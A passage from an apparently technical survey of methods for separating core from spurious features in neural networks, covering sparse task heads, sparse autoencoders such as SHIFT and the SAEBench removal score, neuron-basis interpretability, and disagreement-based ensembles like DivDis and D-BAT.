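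3. Because M is invertible, one can pair each feature j with its own latent k so that N_k contains j. Every task that uses j then needs latent k, so the learned heads use at least as many latents as there are features in the supports. The sparsity constraint does not allow them to use more. A task that does not use j therefore cannot use latent k either, and its support cannot overlap N_k.
4. The tasks that do not use j together use every other feature. None of those features can be in N_k, which leaves only j.

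Each column of M therefore has a single nonzero entry, so M only reorders and rescales.

Lachapelle and colleagues also show how the argument can fail with a few fixed tasks. Take three tasks with weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every pair of features meets the condition on supports, yet a mixing matrix with no zero entries turns the weights into (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Each head still uses exactly two latents, although every latent is now a mixture of all three features.

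### Training the encoder and the heads at two levels

The exact constraint is impractical, because it requires a search over subsets of latents and knowledge of how many features each task really uses. Lachapelle and colleagues replace it with a penalty. For task t, the inner problem fits a head to the current representation:

Ŵₜ = the W that minimizes (1/n) · Σ −log p(y; W·f̂(x)) + λ · Σⱼ ‖W[:, j]‖.

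The penalty adds up the lengths of the weight vectors attached to the latents. If the head has only one output, this is the L1 penalty. The outer problem then adjusts the encoder to minimize the average loss of these fitted heads over all T tasks:

minimize over f̂: (1/(T·n)) · Σₜ Σ −log p(y; Ŵₜ·f̂(x)).

Changing the encoder also changes the heads that solve the inner problem, and the outer step accounts for this through implicit differentiation. The researchers normalize the latents because the encoder could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by scaling up its outputs, which would let the heads use smaller weights.

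One test of the method used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes that differ in six factors, such as wall color and the object's size. Each task had 50 examples, and its label was a randomly weighted sum of a random subset of the factors, plus noise. The score was the average correlation between each true factor and its matching latent. When the factors were uncorrelated, sparse heads scored 0.99, compared with 0.63 without a penalty. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9, sparse heads scored 0.96, compared with 0.79 for a penalty on squared weights.

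Further experiments broke the condition on supports. When the factors always appeared in fixed pairs, the score remained fairly high. When every task used all six factors, sparse heads did poorly, worse than heads trained with a penalty on squared weights. But when every weight was nonzero and many were close to zero, sparse heads did almost as well as in the main experiment.

The experiments do not show how to choose λ on real data. Encoders with very different separation scores can fit held-out examples equally well, so prediction accuracy is a poor guide to whether the features are separate.

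### Sharing features between tasks

On real images, nobody knows the number of true features. If the encoder has more latents than it needs, it can store the same feature twice, and two sparse heads can use different copies. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel et al., 2023) therefore adds a penalty that encourages heads to use the same latents. Its two principles are sparse sufficiency (each task needs only a few latents) and minimality (no feature is duplicated or split across latents).

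Let φ[t, m, c] be the weight that the head for task t places on latent m for class c. With T tasks and C classes per task, the combined penalty is

α · (1/(T·C)) · Σ |φ[t, m, c]| − γ · Σₘ sₘ · log sₘ,

where sₘ is, up to a constant factor, latent m's share of the total absolute weight in all the heads. The first term is the L1 penalty. The second is γ times the entropy of the shares, which is low when the heads concentrate on a few common latents. Suppose that two heads need the same feature, which the encoder has stored twice. If both use the same copy, the entropy is zero, while if each uses its own copy, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The L1 term is the same in both cases.

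Fumero and colleagues also train at two levels. In each round, they create tasks from random subsets of a dataset's classes, fit the penalized heads on some images of those classes, and update the encoder according to the heads' errors on other images of them. They prove their own identifiability result, which covers cases where the number of features is unknown but assumes that the features are independent. They say that the result's assumptions probably fail on real data.

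In one experiment on images of simple shapes, each of 18 tasks depended on two factors, and other factors could correlate spuriously with the task's label. The encoder had six latents for three true factors. On a scale where 100 means a one-to-one match between latents and factors, the score was 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with the sparsity penalty alone and 98.8 with both penalties. When γ was above 0.25, the heads used too few latents. On a broader set of tasks with the same kind of images, the penalties raised the score from 16.6 to 69.9, but accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.8%.

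### Results under distribution shift

For natural images there are no true factors to compare with, so Fumero and colleagues measured accuracy under distribution shift. They fitted the final head in the same way for their encoder and for one with standard training. On Waterbirds, they used random training images with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which leaves the correlation between bird and background in place:

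| Waterbirds group | Standard training | Sparse and shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 52.1% | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.0% | 95.5% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 21 points without group labels for fitting the encoder or the head, but it was still far below the 92.9% that DFR had reached with a group-balanced set. On CivilComments, the method beat both standard training and group DRO on worst-group accuracy.

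The theorems do not readily explain the Waterbirds result. The dataset has only two classes, so if tasks were built by picking random subsets of classes, every task would be the same classification problem on a different sample of images, and the supports would hardly vary. The comparison also changes the whole training procedure, not just the penalties, so part of the gain may come from testing each head on images it was not fitted to.

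The gains on other datasets were smaller. On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, accuracy at detecting tumors rose from 70.3% to 74.1%, with no change (93.2%) on slides from the training hospitals. Fumero and colleagues suggest that the sharing penalty favored features that were useful for all three training hospitals over marks specific to one of them. On three collections in which the style or source of the pictures changes between training and testing, average accuracy rose by between 1.0 and 3.4 points:

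| Collection | Standard training | Sparse and shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 70.9% |

With only one labeled example per class to fit the head, the gain on VLCS was larger, from 59.7% to 68.2%.

### When every task shares the shortcut

A task's support is the set of features that help to predict the label in its training data, whether they are core or spurious. Suppose an encoder is trained to tell pairs of bird species apart, where mallards and gulls usually appear on water, and robins and woodpeckers among trees. The background helps to tell mallards from robins, so it belongs to that task's support. It is of little use for telling mallards from gulls, so the head has to rely on the bird. If the tasks include pairs like mallards and gulls, sparsity can push the bird's shape and the background into separate latents.

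If every task distinguishes a water species from a forest species, the background is in every support. An encoder could then store β + g and g instead of the bird feature β and the background feature g. The target 3β + g would become 3(β + g) − 2g, which still has two nonzero weights, so mixing the background into the bird latent would not make the head less sparse. However, a head that used only the mixed latent would still depend on the background. A task that used the bird alone would distinguish the two encodings, because 2β would become 2(β + g) − 2g and need two weights instead of one.

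Some task therefore has to use the same core feature without the spurious one. Ignoring the spurious feature is not enough, because a task about the time of day might use only the lighting, which would not help to separate the bird from the background.

The sharing penalty is meant to prevent duplicate features, but it can also favor a spurious feature that all the tasks have in common. Suppose that each of ten tasks has its own core feature, which is right 90% of the time, and that the background is right 95% of the time in all of them. The entropy of the shares is zero if every head uses the background, but log 10, or about 2.3, if each head uses its own core feature. The penalty therefore favors the background, which is already the more accurate feature.

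Even when the features are perfectly separated, the head that distinguishes mallards from robins may still rely on the background, as in the example with one task. But this is easier to correct than it would be without the separation, because a sparse head on separate latents needs relatively few examples in which the background does not predict the label.

### Images of a class as views of the same thing

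Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, offer another explanation of why this kind of training works. They consider several views of the same underlying state, such as a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test, where each view depends on only some of the latent variables. They train encoders to give matching outputs for all the views while keeping the outputs' entropy high, which prevents the encoders from outputting a constant. They prove that this recovers the block of variables the views share, up to a smooth invertible function, even if the variables are causally related.

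Yao and colleagues interpret different images of one class as views that share the information the classification task needs. This could explain why Fumero and colleagues' method works on real data, where the features are probably dependent. Yao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with six causally related variables and four views. They computed the labels from the variables common to the views, and a classifier reached 99% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. The result fits their explanation, but because the labels were computed from the shared variables, it does not show what produced the gains on photographs. Fumero and colleagues' result is limited to independent variables, but Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem is not, although Yao and colleagues describe both as having this limit.

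The explanation has the same difficulty with shortcuts. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, two random images of waterbirds have the same type of background 90.5% of the time. An encoder that had to produce exactly the same output for both images would leave out the background because it differs in the other 9.5% of pairs, but an encoder that only had to match the outputs approximately might keep it. If the correlation is complete, images in the class share the background as much as they share the bird, so under the theory the encoder recovers both in one block without separating them.

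Yao and colleagues prove that if two blocks are identifiable, so is their intersection. For example, if one set of views shares the bird and the background, and another shares the bird and the lighting, the bird alone is identifiable. The second set of views serves the same purpose as a task that uses the bird but not the background.

### Learning rates, compressibility and robustness

Sparsity can also describe the whole network or its activity rather than the head. A network has sparse activations if few of its latents are active on any one input, a property sparse autoencoders are built to produce. A network is compressible if it still works after many of its neurons are removed. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) examines how these properties relate to spurious features.

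The learning rate is the size of the steps that training takes. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates, in most cases until they classified every training image correctly. They then measured accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, or worst-group accuracy for CelebA. To measure compressibility, they removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons and calculated the average share of accuracy that remained. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the learning rates:

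| Network and dataset | Test accuracy | Accuracy kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, colored digits | 68.3–91.5% | 25–77% |
| ResNet-18, digits joined to photographs | 26.2–47.5% | 31–74% |
| ResNet-18, pairs of digits | 85.4–95.6% | 29–71% |
| Swin Transformer, CelebA | 40.9–48.2% | 34–61% |
| Fully connected network, digits joined to photographs | 35.2–35.4% | 93–94% |

Both measures generally rose with the learning rate. The fully connected network was an exception, although the researchers tried a narrower range of rates on it.

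The proposed explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the spurious feature. Its confident mistakes on minority images then dominate the loss. Suppose that 2.5% of the images are in minority groups and the network favors the spurious answer by a margin of 1 on every image. The minority images then account for about 10% of the total loss. If the margin grows to 5, they account for 95%. The effect resembles giving extra weight to the minority groups, as automatic feature reweighting does, and it also requires some minority images in the training data. In the experiments, the minority images' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with test accuracy.

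The researchers set the learning rate themselves, so the experiments show that it affected both robustness and compressibility in these networks, but not that compressibility made the networks robust. Several of the results suggest that the learning rate affected each property separately. As the learning rate increased, test accuracy improved before activations became sparser, so Barsbey and colleagues consider sparse activations a "downstream effect" rather than the reason for the robustness. Averaging the weights of several models also separated robustness from compressibility.

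A comparison of other training settings supports the same conclusion. On digits joined to photographs, varying the strength of a method that seeks flat regions of the loss raised the accuracy kept after pruning to as much as 77%, but test accuracy never exceeded 34.1%. Varying the learning rate gave at most 69% accuracy kept after pruning and 47.5% test accuracy. The best accuracy with an L1 penalty on the network's weights (46.1%) was nearly the same as with a penalty on squared weights (47.1%), although only the L1 penalty tends to set weights to exactly zero.

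## Sparse autoencoders and the removal of spurious latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no tasks or labels, whereas sparse heads can separate features only when there are many suitable tasks to train on. The SAE takes the activations of a trained network, which are the vectors its layers produce, and re-encodes each as a much longer vector whose entries, called latents, are mostly zero. If a latent responds only to the spurious feature, a person can recognize it and set it to zero without changing the rest of the network. Several methods remove spurious latents this way, and they differ mainly in who or what decides that a latent is spurious.

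### How a sparse autoencoder works

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. For an activation x, the SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E), x̂ = W_D·h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input. The columns vⱼ of the decoder matrix W_D are fixed at length 1, so training cannot reduce the penalty just by rescaling the latents.

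The reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of hⱼ·vⱼ, so setting latent j to zero subtracts only hⱼ·vⱼ. Researchers often add the reconstruction error back after such an edit, because it can be large. For the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

The code is longer than the activation because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. One SAE for CLIP has 49,152 latents for 768 coordinates.

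### SHIFT: a person judges the latents

Marks and colleagues used SAEs to remove gender from a profession classifier. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

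Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier relies on each latent. If C(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct label, the effect of a latent is the increase in −log C(y | x) when the latent is set to zero. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so the researchers approximate the effects with gradients and keep only the latents with large ones.
2. Have a person inspect each remaining latent, using the passages of ordinary text that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change when it is removed.
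3. Set the latents that the person considers irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the edited classifier on the same biased data.

The first step left 67 latents, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women in biographies of women. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender accuracy" is how often the output matches the person's gender if we read "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so it should be close to 50%.

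| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
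| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier that receives only the similarity between the text's representation and a set of named concepts.

The accuracy on biographies that break the correlation, those of female professors and male nurses, can be calculated from the first two columns as profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points. It was 24.5% for the original classifier, 84.5% after SHIFT and 91.1% after retraining. The 62.9% in the sixth row cannot be right if the groups are equal in size. The same calculation gives an average of 84.2% for these two groups, so if one were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. The table is therefore poor evidence that latents chosen by people work better than those chosen using labels, but it does show that they work about as well.

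The training labels do not distinguish profession from gender, so SHIFT relies on a person who knows that gender does not determine whether someone is a nurse. That person needs no gender labels and, in principle, no advance warning that gender is the problem. But the researchers who judged the latents had built the dataset, so they knew what to look for. An unexpected shortcut might be harder to spot among 67 latents.

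### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

Human inspection is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT in their test suite, SAEBench. They train one classifier on biased data and a second to predict the spurious feature, such as gender. They then zero the n latents that contribute most to the second classifier's output and measure the first classifier's accuracy. The choice of latents therefore depends on the gender labels used to train the second classifier.

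The Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means that the removal did not help, and a score of 1 means that it closed the whole gap. Applied to Marks and colleagues' profession accuracies, the formula gives

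(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 ≈ 0.86.

Scores on the benchmark are usually much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured a widely used SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Removing 10 latents gave a score of 0.17, and removing 500 gave 0.35. Benchmark scores may be lower partly because SHIFT edits latents throughout the network, while the benchmark edits a single layer.

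Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and the Matryoshka type had the best SCR scores. This type uses nested sets of latents to learn concepts at several levels of detail at once. For most other types, the score fell as the number of latents grew. The Matryoshka type did not have this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent to have a dot product of 1. The constraint nearly eliminated dead latents (those that never activate), which made up about 20% of the latents in a standard SAE with 4,096 latents. It raised SCR at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 latents were active at a time. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines several SAEs, for example by training each new one on the error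 left by the previous ones. It reports that ensembles can remove spurious correlations better than a single SAE with the same total number of latents.

Chanin's audit casts doubt on all these rankings. It used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so the true quality of an SAE could be calculated. When the score was based on removing 10 latents, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a hand-built SAE that represented its features perfectly. The correlation between the score and how well an SAE recovered the true features was 0.65 with 10 latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. The correlation may fall because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the spurious feature, so removing hundreds mostly deletes other information.

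The score also behaved oddly on Gemma-2-2B, falling as the SAEs received more training when 500 latents were removed. With 10 removed, it still fell for two of the four SAEs. A high score means that the removal improved the biased classifier on that task, but it is weak evidence that one SAE separates features better than another.

### Latents that mix and split concepts

The sparsity penalty does not always favor one latent per feature. In the bird example with entangled coordinates β + g and β − g, the four groups have these activations:

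| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Landbird | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |

An SAE could have separate latents for waterbird, landbird, water and land. Each image would then activate two latents at about 1.41, for a penalty of 2.83λ. Another SAE could have one latent for each of the four groups, so that each image would activate one latent at 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the second because its penalty is lower.

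Removing water from the first SAE means zeroing its one water latent. A waterbird on water then becomes (1, 1) and a landbird on water becomes (−1, −1), which are still easy to tell apart. In the second SAE, two latents respond to water, and zeroing both turns every bird on water into (0, 0), which removes the information about the bird as well as the background.

A real network has far too many features for every combination to get its own latent, but milder versions of the problem occur. Karvonen and colleagues describe one called absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with latents for "pig" and "mammal" would activate both on text about pigs. It can reduce its sparsity penalty by making the "mammal" latent mean "mammal, except pigs". A latent for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. If a latent for the spurious feature had similar gaps, zeroing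 it would leave the feature in place on the inputs it misses.

Larger SAEs also tend to split a broad concept into several narrow ones, so removing the concept requires finding all of them. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why most types of SAE scored lower on SCR as they grew. The latents also change when an SAE is retrained, and Chanin cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% reappear when the same SAE is trained again from a different random start.

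### Comparisons with simple probes

According to Chanin's summary, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that sparse classifiers on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the original activations, including when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the distribution shifted. This suggests that latents are not clean units of meaning, since classifiers built on such units should do well with little data. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs were also worse at steering a model's behavior than prompts or differences between average activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results the same year.

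These results matter most for automated methods like the one in SAEBench. Anyone with gender labels can, without an SAE, fit and remove a linear direction for gender, as Fein and colleagues did for answer length, or balance the groups and fit a new head. The comparisons are less relevant to SHIFT, which is meant for cases where nobody has labeled the spurious feature. In those cases, a list of latents might draw attention to a feature that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

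### Suppressing latents in CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to images. CLIP can classify an image without a trained head by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". The researchers split the training images by whether the spurious feature was present and selected every latent whose average activation was higher in the images with the feature by more than a threshold τ. They chose τ by its effect on group accuracy in validation data, so the selection again depended on labels.

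On CelebA, the researchers reversed the usual task by predicting gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers. All the reported worst-group figures are multiples of 1/180, so this gain may come from only six images. Zeroing CLIP's own neurons by the same rule did not improve worst-group accuracy at those layers. On Waterbirds, the best SAE raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, and to 36.6% when the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points.

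The method for selecting latents may partly explain the weak result on Waterbirds. In the original training set, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land. A latent that was 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird would therefore average 0.84 higher on water images, even if it ignored the background completely. A perfect water latent would average 1 higher, which leaves the threshold little room to separate the two.

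A third test avoided this problem. CLIP often misclassifies an image with a misleading word written on it, such as a photo of a dog labeled "tiger". Joseph and colleagues added words to ordinary images and compared each altered set with the originals, which differed only in the text. They selected 495 latents, about 1% of the total. Zeroing them raised accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points. A specialized defense that adds a learned token to the captions reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections.

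### Fifty labeled images

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. The method trains an SAE on the representation just before the head of an image classifier. For each latent, it calculates the correlation between the latent's activation and a label that is 1 if the image contains the spurious feature and 0 otherwise. It then zeroes the 1% of latents with the highest correlations, decodes the result and passes it to the original head.

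They tested the method on Waterbirds and on skin lesions with colored patches, which Le and colleagues had used to test DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labeled images from each group. AlexNet is an older, simpler network than ResNet-50.

| | Lesions, AlexNet | Lesions, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, AlexNet | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.6% | 33.5% | 20.2% | 67.9% |
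| Subsampling to equal groups | 45.2% | 27.7% | 53.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | 47.0% | 20.6% | 58.4% | 78.4% |
| SAE, all four groups (100 labels) | 52.8% | 74.9% | 41.2% | 83.3% |
| SAE, one class only (50 labels) | 51.6% | 74.3% | 45.6% | 81.8% |

The SAE did best in three of the four columns, but both other methods beat it on Waterbirds with AlexNet. Its advantage also shrinks with more labels. On lesions with 200 images per group, the SAE reached 74.8% and DFR 73.0% with ResNet-50, while DFR was ahead by 66.1% to 58.9% with AlexNet.

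DFR has to estimate a weight for each of 2,048 coordinates from 100 images, while the SAE method only has to rank latents by their correlation with the spurious feature. The last row is the most useful in practice because it needs labels only for benign images, half of which have patches in this dataset. The 50 labels can therefore come from common kinds of images, and nobody has to find malignant lesions with patches, which are nearly absent from the training data. Since the diagnosis is the same in every labeled image, a latent that responds only to the diagnosis cannot correlate with the patch.

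On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy stayed about the same until the researchers had zeroed more than 70% of the latents. They take this as a sign of a stable separation between core and spurious features. But accuracy would also hold steady if many of the latents were rarely active or had little effect on the head, so the SAE may have had more latents than it needed.

### Removing directions during training

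Removing a latent after training can leave a classifier that gives the core feature too little weight. Suppose bird and background always match and the representation is (β, 5g), where β encodes the bird and g the background, so the background coordinate is five times as large. Gradient descent starting from zero gives the background five times the weight, so the background contributes 25 times as much to the score as the bird. If the total score for a waterbird on water is 5.2, the background supplies 5.0 and the bird 0.2. Deleting the background afterward leaves a score of 0.2, and a little noise could reverse its sign.

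Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes the unwanted directions during training, after someone has chosen them as in SHIFT. The network then cannot reduce its loss by using those directions, so in the example the weight on the bird would keep growing until the bird alone accounted for the labels. The method needs no counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, because the choice of directions supplies the information that the labels lack. The optional last step of SHIFT works similarly, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 89.0%.

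The result depends on choosing the right directions. If one of them also encoded part of the core feature, training would push the network to replace that part with anything else that predicted the label, including spurious features nobody had noticed.

### Are the original neurons clean enough?

Researchers use SAEs because they believe that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues planned to try SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. Earlier results on image encoders were more mixed. Darbinyan and colleagues found that the coordinates of ResNet-50 partly lined up with bird and background, while those of DINOv2 did not.

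Several studies from 2026 challenge this belief for language models. They examine the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the small networks inside each transformer layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that these units are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces its output.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With later architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates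 that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reached a compatible conclusion, that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to a model's activations at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using automated descriptions of them and the text that activated them. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

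Many neurons can represent the same feature, even when each has one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token in one large model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Someone looking for every neuron that carries gender would therefore have more candidates to check in a larger model.

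SHIFT might still work on the hidden units that the 2026 studies examined, even though it failed when Marks and colleagues applied it to neurons. Their "neurons" were instead coordinates of the vectors that pass between parts of the network, where the outputs of many components are added together. Repeating the profession experiment on hidden units would test this directly and would not require training an SAE.

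## Classifiers trained to disagree: DivDis, D-BAT and ACE

SHIFT relies on a person to judge dozens of latents one at a time. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE instead train a few classifiers that all fit the training labels but make different predictions on new images. Choosing the right classifier then takes only a person's judgment or a few extra labels. To find these classifiers, the methods need target images, usually unlabeled, some of which break the link between the label and the spurious feature.

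### Why an ordinary ensemble repeats itself

An ordinary ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. When bird and background always match in the training data, classifying by either one gives zero training loss, so one member could use the bird and another the background. In practice the members learn similar rules, because simplicity bias affects all of them, whatever their starting weights.

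The members can also be alike without all using the same single feature. Lee and colleagues trained networks on points with three coordinates and measured how strongly each network's output correlated with each coordinate. Networks trained independently all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while heads trained to differ relied mainly on different coordinates.

On completely correlated Waterbirds, an ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labeled target images to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither was good. Lee and colleagues' DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads, the better one chosen the same way.

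### Earlier work with gradients

Ross and colleagues (2018) and Teney and colleagues (2021) had already tried to make classifiers differ by constraining their gradients. A classifier's gradient shows which small changes to its input would change its score most. For two heads g₁ and g₂ on a representation h, Teney and colleagues penalize

∇ₕg₁(h) · ∇ₕg₂(h),

where each gradient is that of the head's top score. If one head uses only a bird coordinate and the other only a background coordinate, their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the product is zero. For linear heads the gradients are just the weight vectors, so this resembles ODIN's penalty on its quality and length heads.

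However, perpendicular gradients do not guarantee different features. If the representation stores the background in two coordinates, each head can use a different copy, and the two heads will make the same predictions. *Agree to Disagree* suggests that this kind of redundancy is probably why the penalty worked poorly with two heads, whereas Teney and colleagues had used up to 96 heads.

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on collages of four small pictures. In training, each picture in a collage predicted the label perfectly. The table shows how well the best classifier in each collection recognized each picture when the four no longer matched, where chance accuracy is 50%.

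| | Digit | House number | Garment | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, 16×16 pixels | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 16×16 pixels | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, 32×32 pixels | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 32×32 pixels | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

With larger images, classifiers trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digit. DivDis was less sensitive to image size because it compares predictions rather than gradients, but it hardly learned the photograph at either size.

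### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate") trains one encoder with several heads, usually two. Every head has to fit the training labels, and every pair of heads should make statistically independent predictions on the target data. Let p(a, b) be the share of target images for which one head predicts a and the other b, and let p(a) and p(b) be each head's overall shares. The mutual information between the predictions is

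I(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

summed over all combinations of a and b. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction does not help to guess the other's. The full loss is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The cross-entropy term CE uses the labeled training data, and the other two terms use the unlabeled target data. The last term keeps the overall distribution of each head's predictions close to a preset label distribution p(y), often that of the training set. Without it, a head could reduce the mutual information to zero by giving every target image the same label, because a constant prediction is independent of the other heads' predictions.

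Lee and colleagues chose independence over simple disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every image even though both use the same feature. Mutual information is equally high for identical and exactly opposite predictions, so the loss penalizes both.

### D-BAT: opposite predictions

D-BAT, the method introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, does reward simple disagreement. It trains a network h₁ in the standard way, and then a separate network h₂ that fits the training labels while disagreeing with h₁ on the unlabeled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each label, the penalty for an unlabeled image is

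A = −log [p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would disagree if a label were sampled independently from each network's predicted probabilities. If h₁ gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and h₂ gives it 0.1, the probability of disagreement is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If both give it 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. The loss for h₂ is its training loss plus α times the average penalty.

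The D-BAT paper justifies this with a worst-case argument. Suppose an unknown classifier is correct on both the training and the target data. The errors of h₁ on the target images are then its disagreements with that classifier, and there can be no more of them than its disagreements with the most different classifier that fits the training labels. Finding this most different classifier therefore bounds the error of h₁ and also produces an alternative to it. The paper proves that if two binary features always match in training and never match in the unlabeled data, and h₁ uses one of them, the best h₂ uses the other.

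They train the networks in sequence because simultaneous training was unstable and could lose the simplest classifier, which may be the right one. Because the networks are separate, h₂ can also learn a feature that the encoder of h₁ discarded.

### ACE: disagreement on the likeliest images

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, require the heads to disagree on only some of the target images. They call the share of target images on which the underlying concepts conflict the mix rate, and the user of ACE sets a lower bound r̄ for it. With two heads and N unlabeled images, training repeats these steps:

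1. For each image, calculate the probability that head 1 predicts 0 and head 2 predicts 1, which is p₁(0) · p₂(1), and the probability of the opposite combination, p₁(1) · p₂(0).
2. Select the N · r̄/2 images with the highest probability of the (0, 1) combination and the same number for (1, 0).
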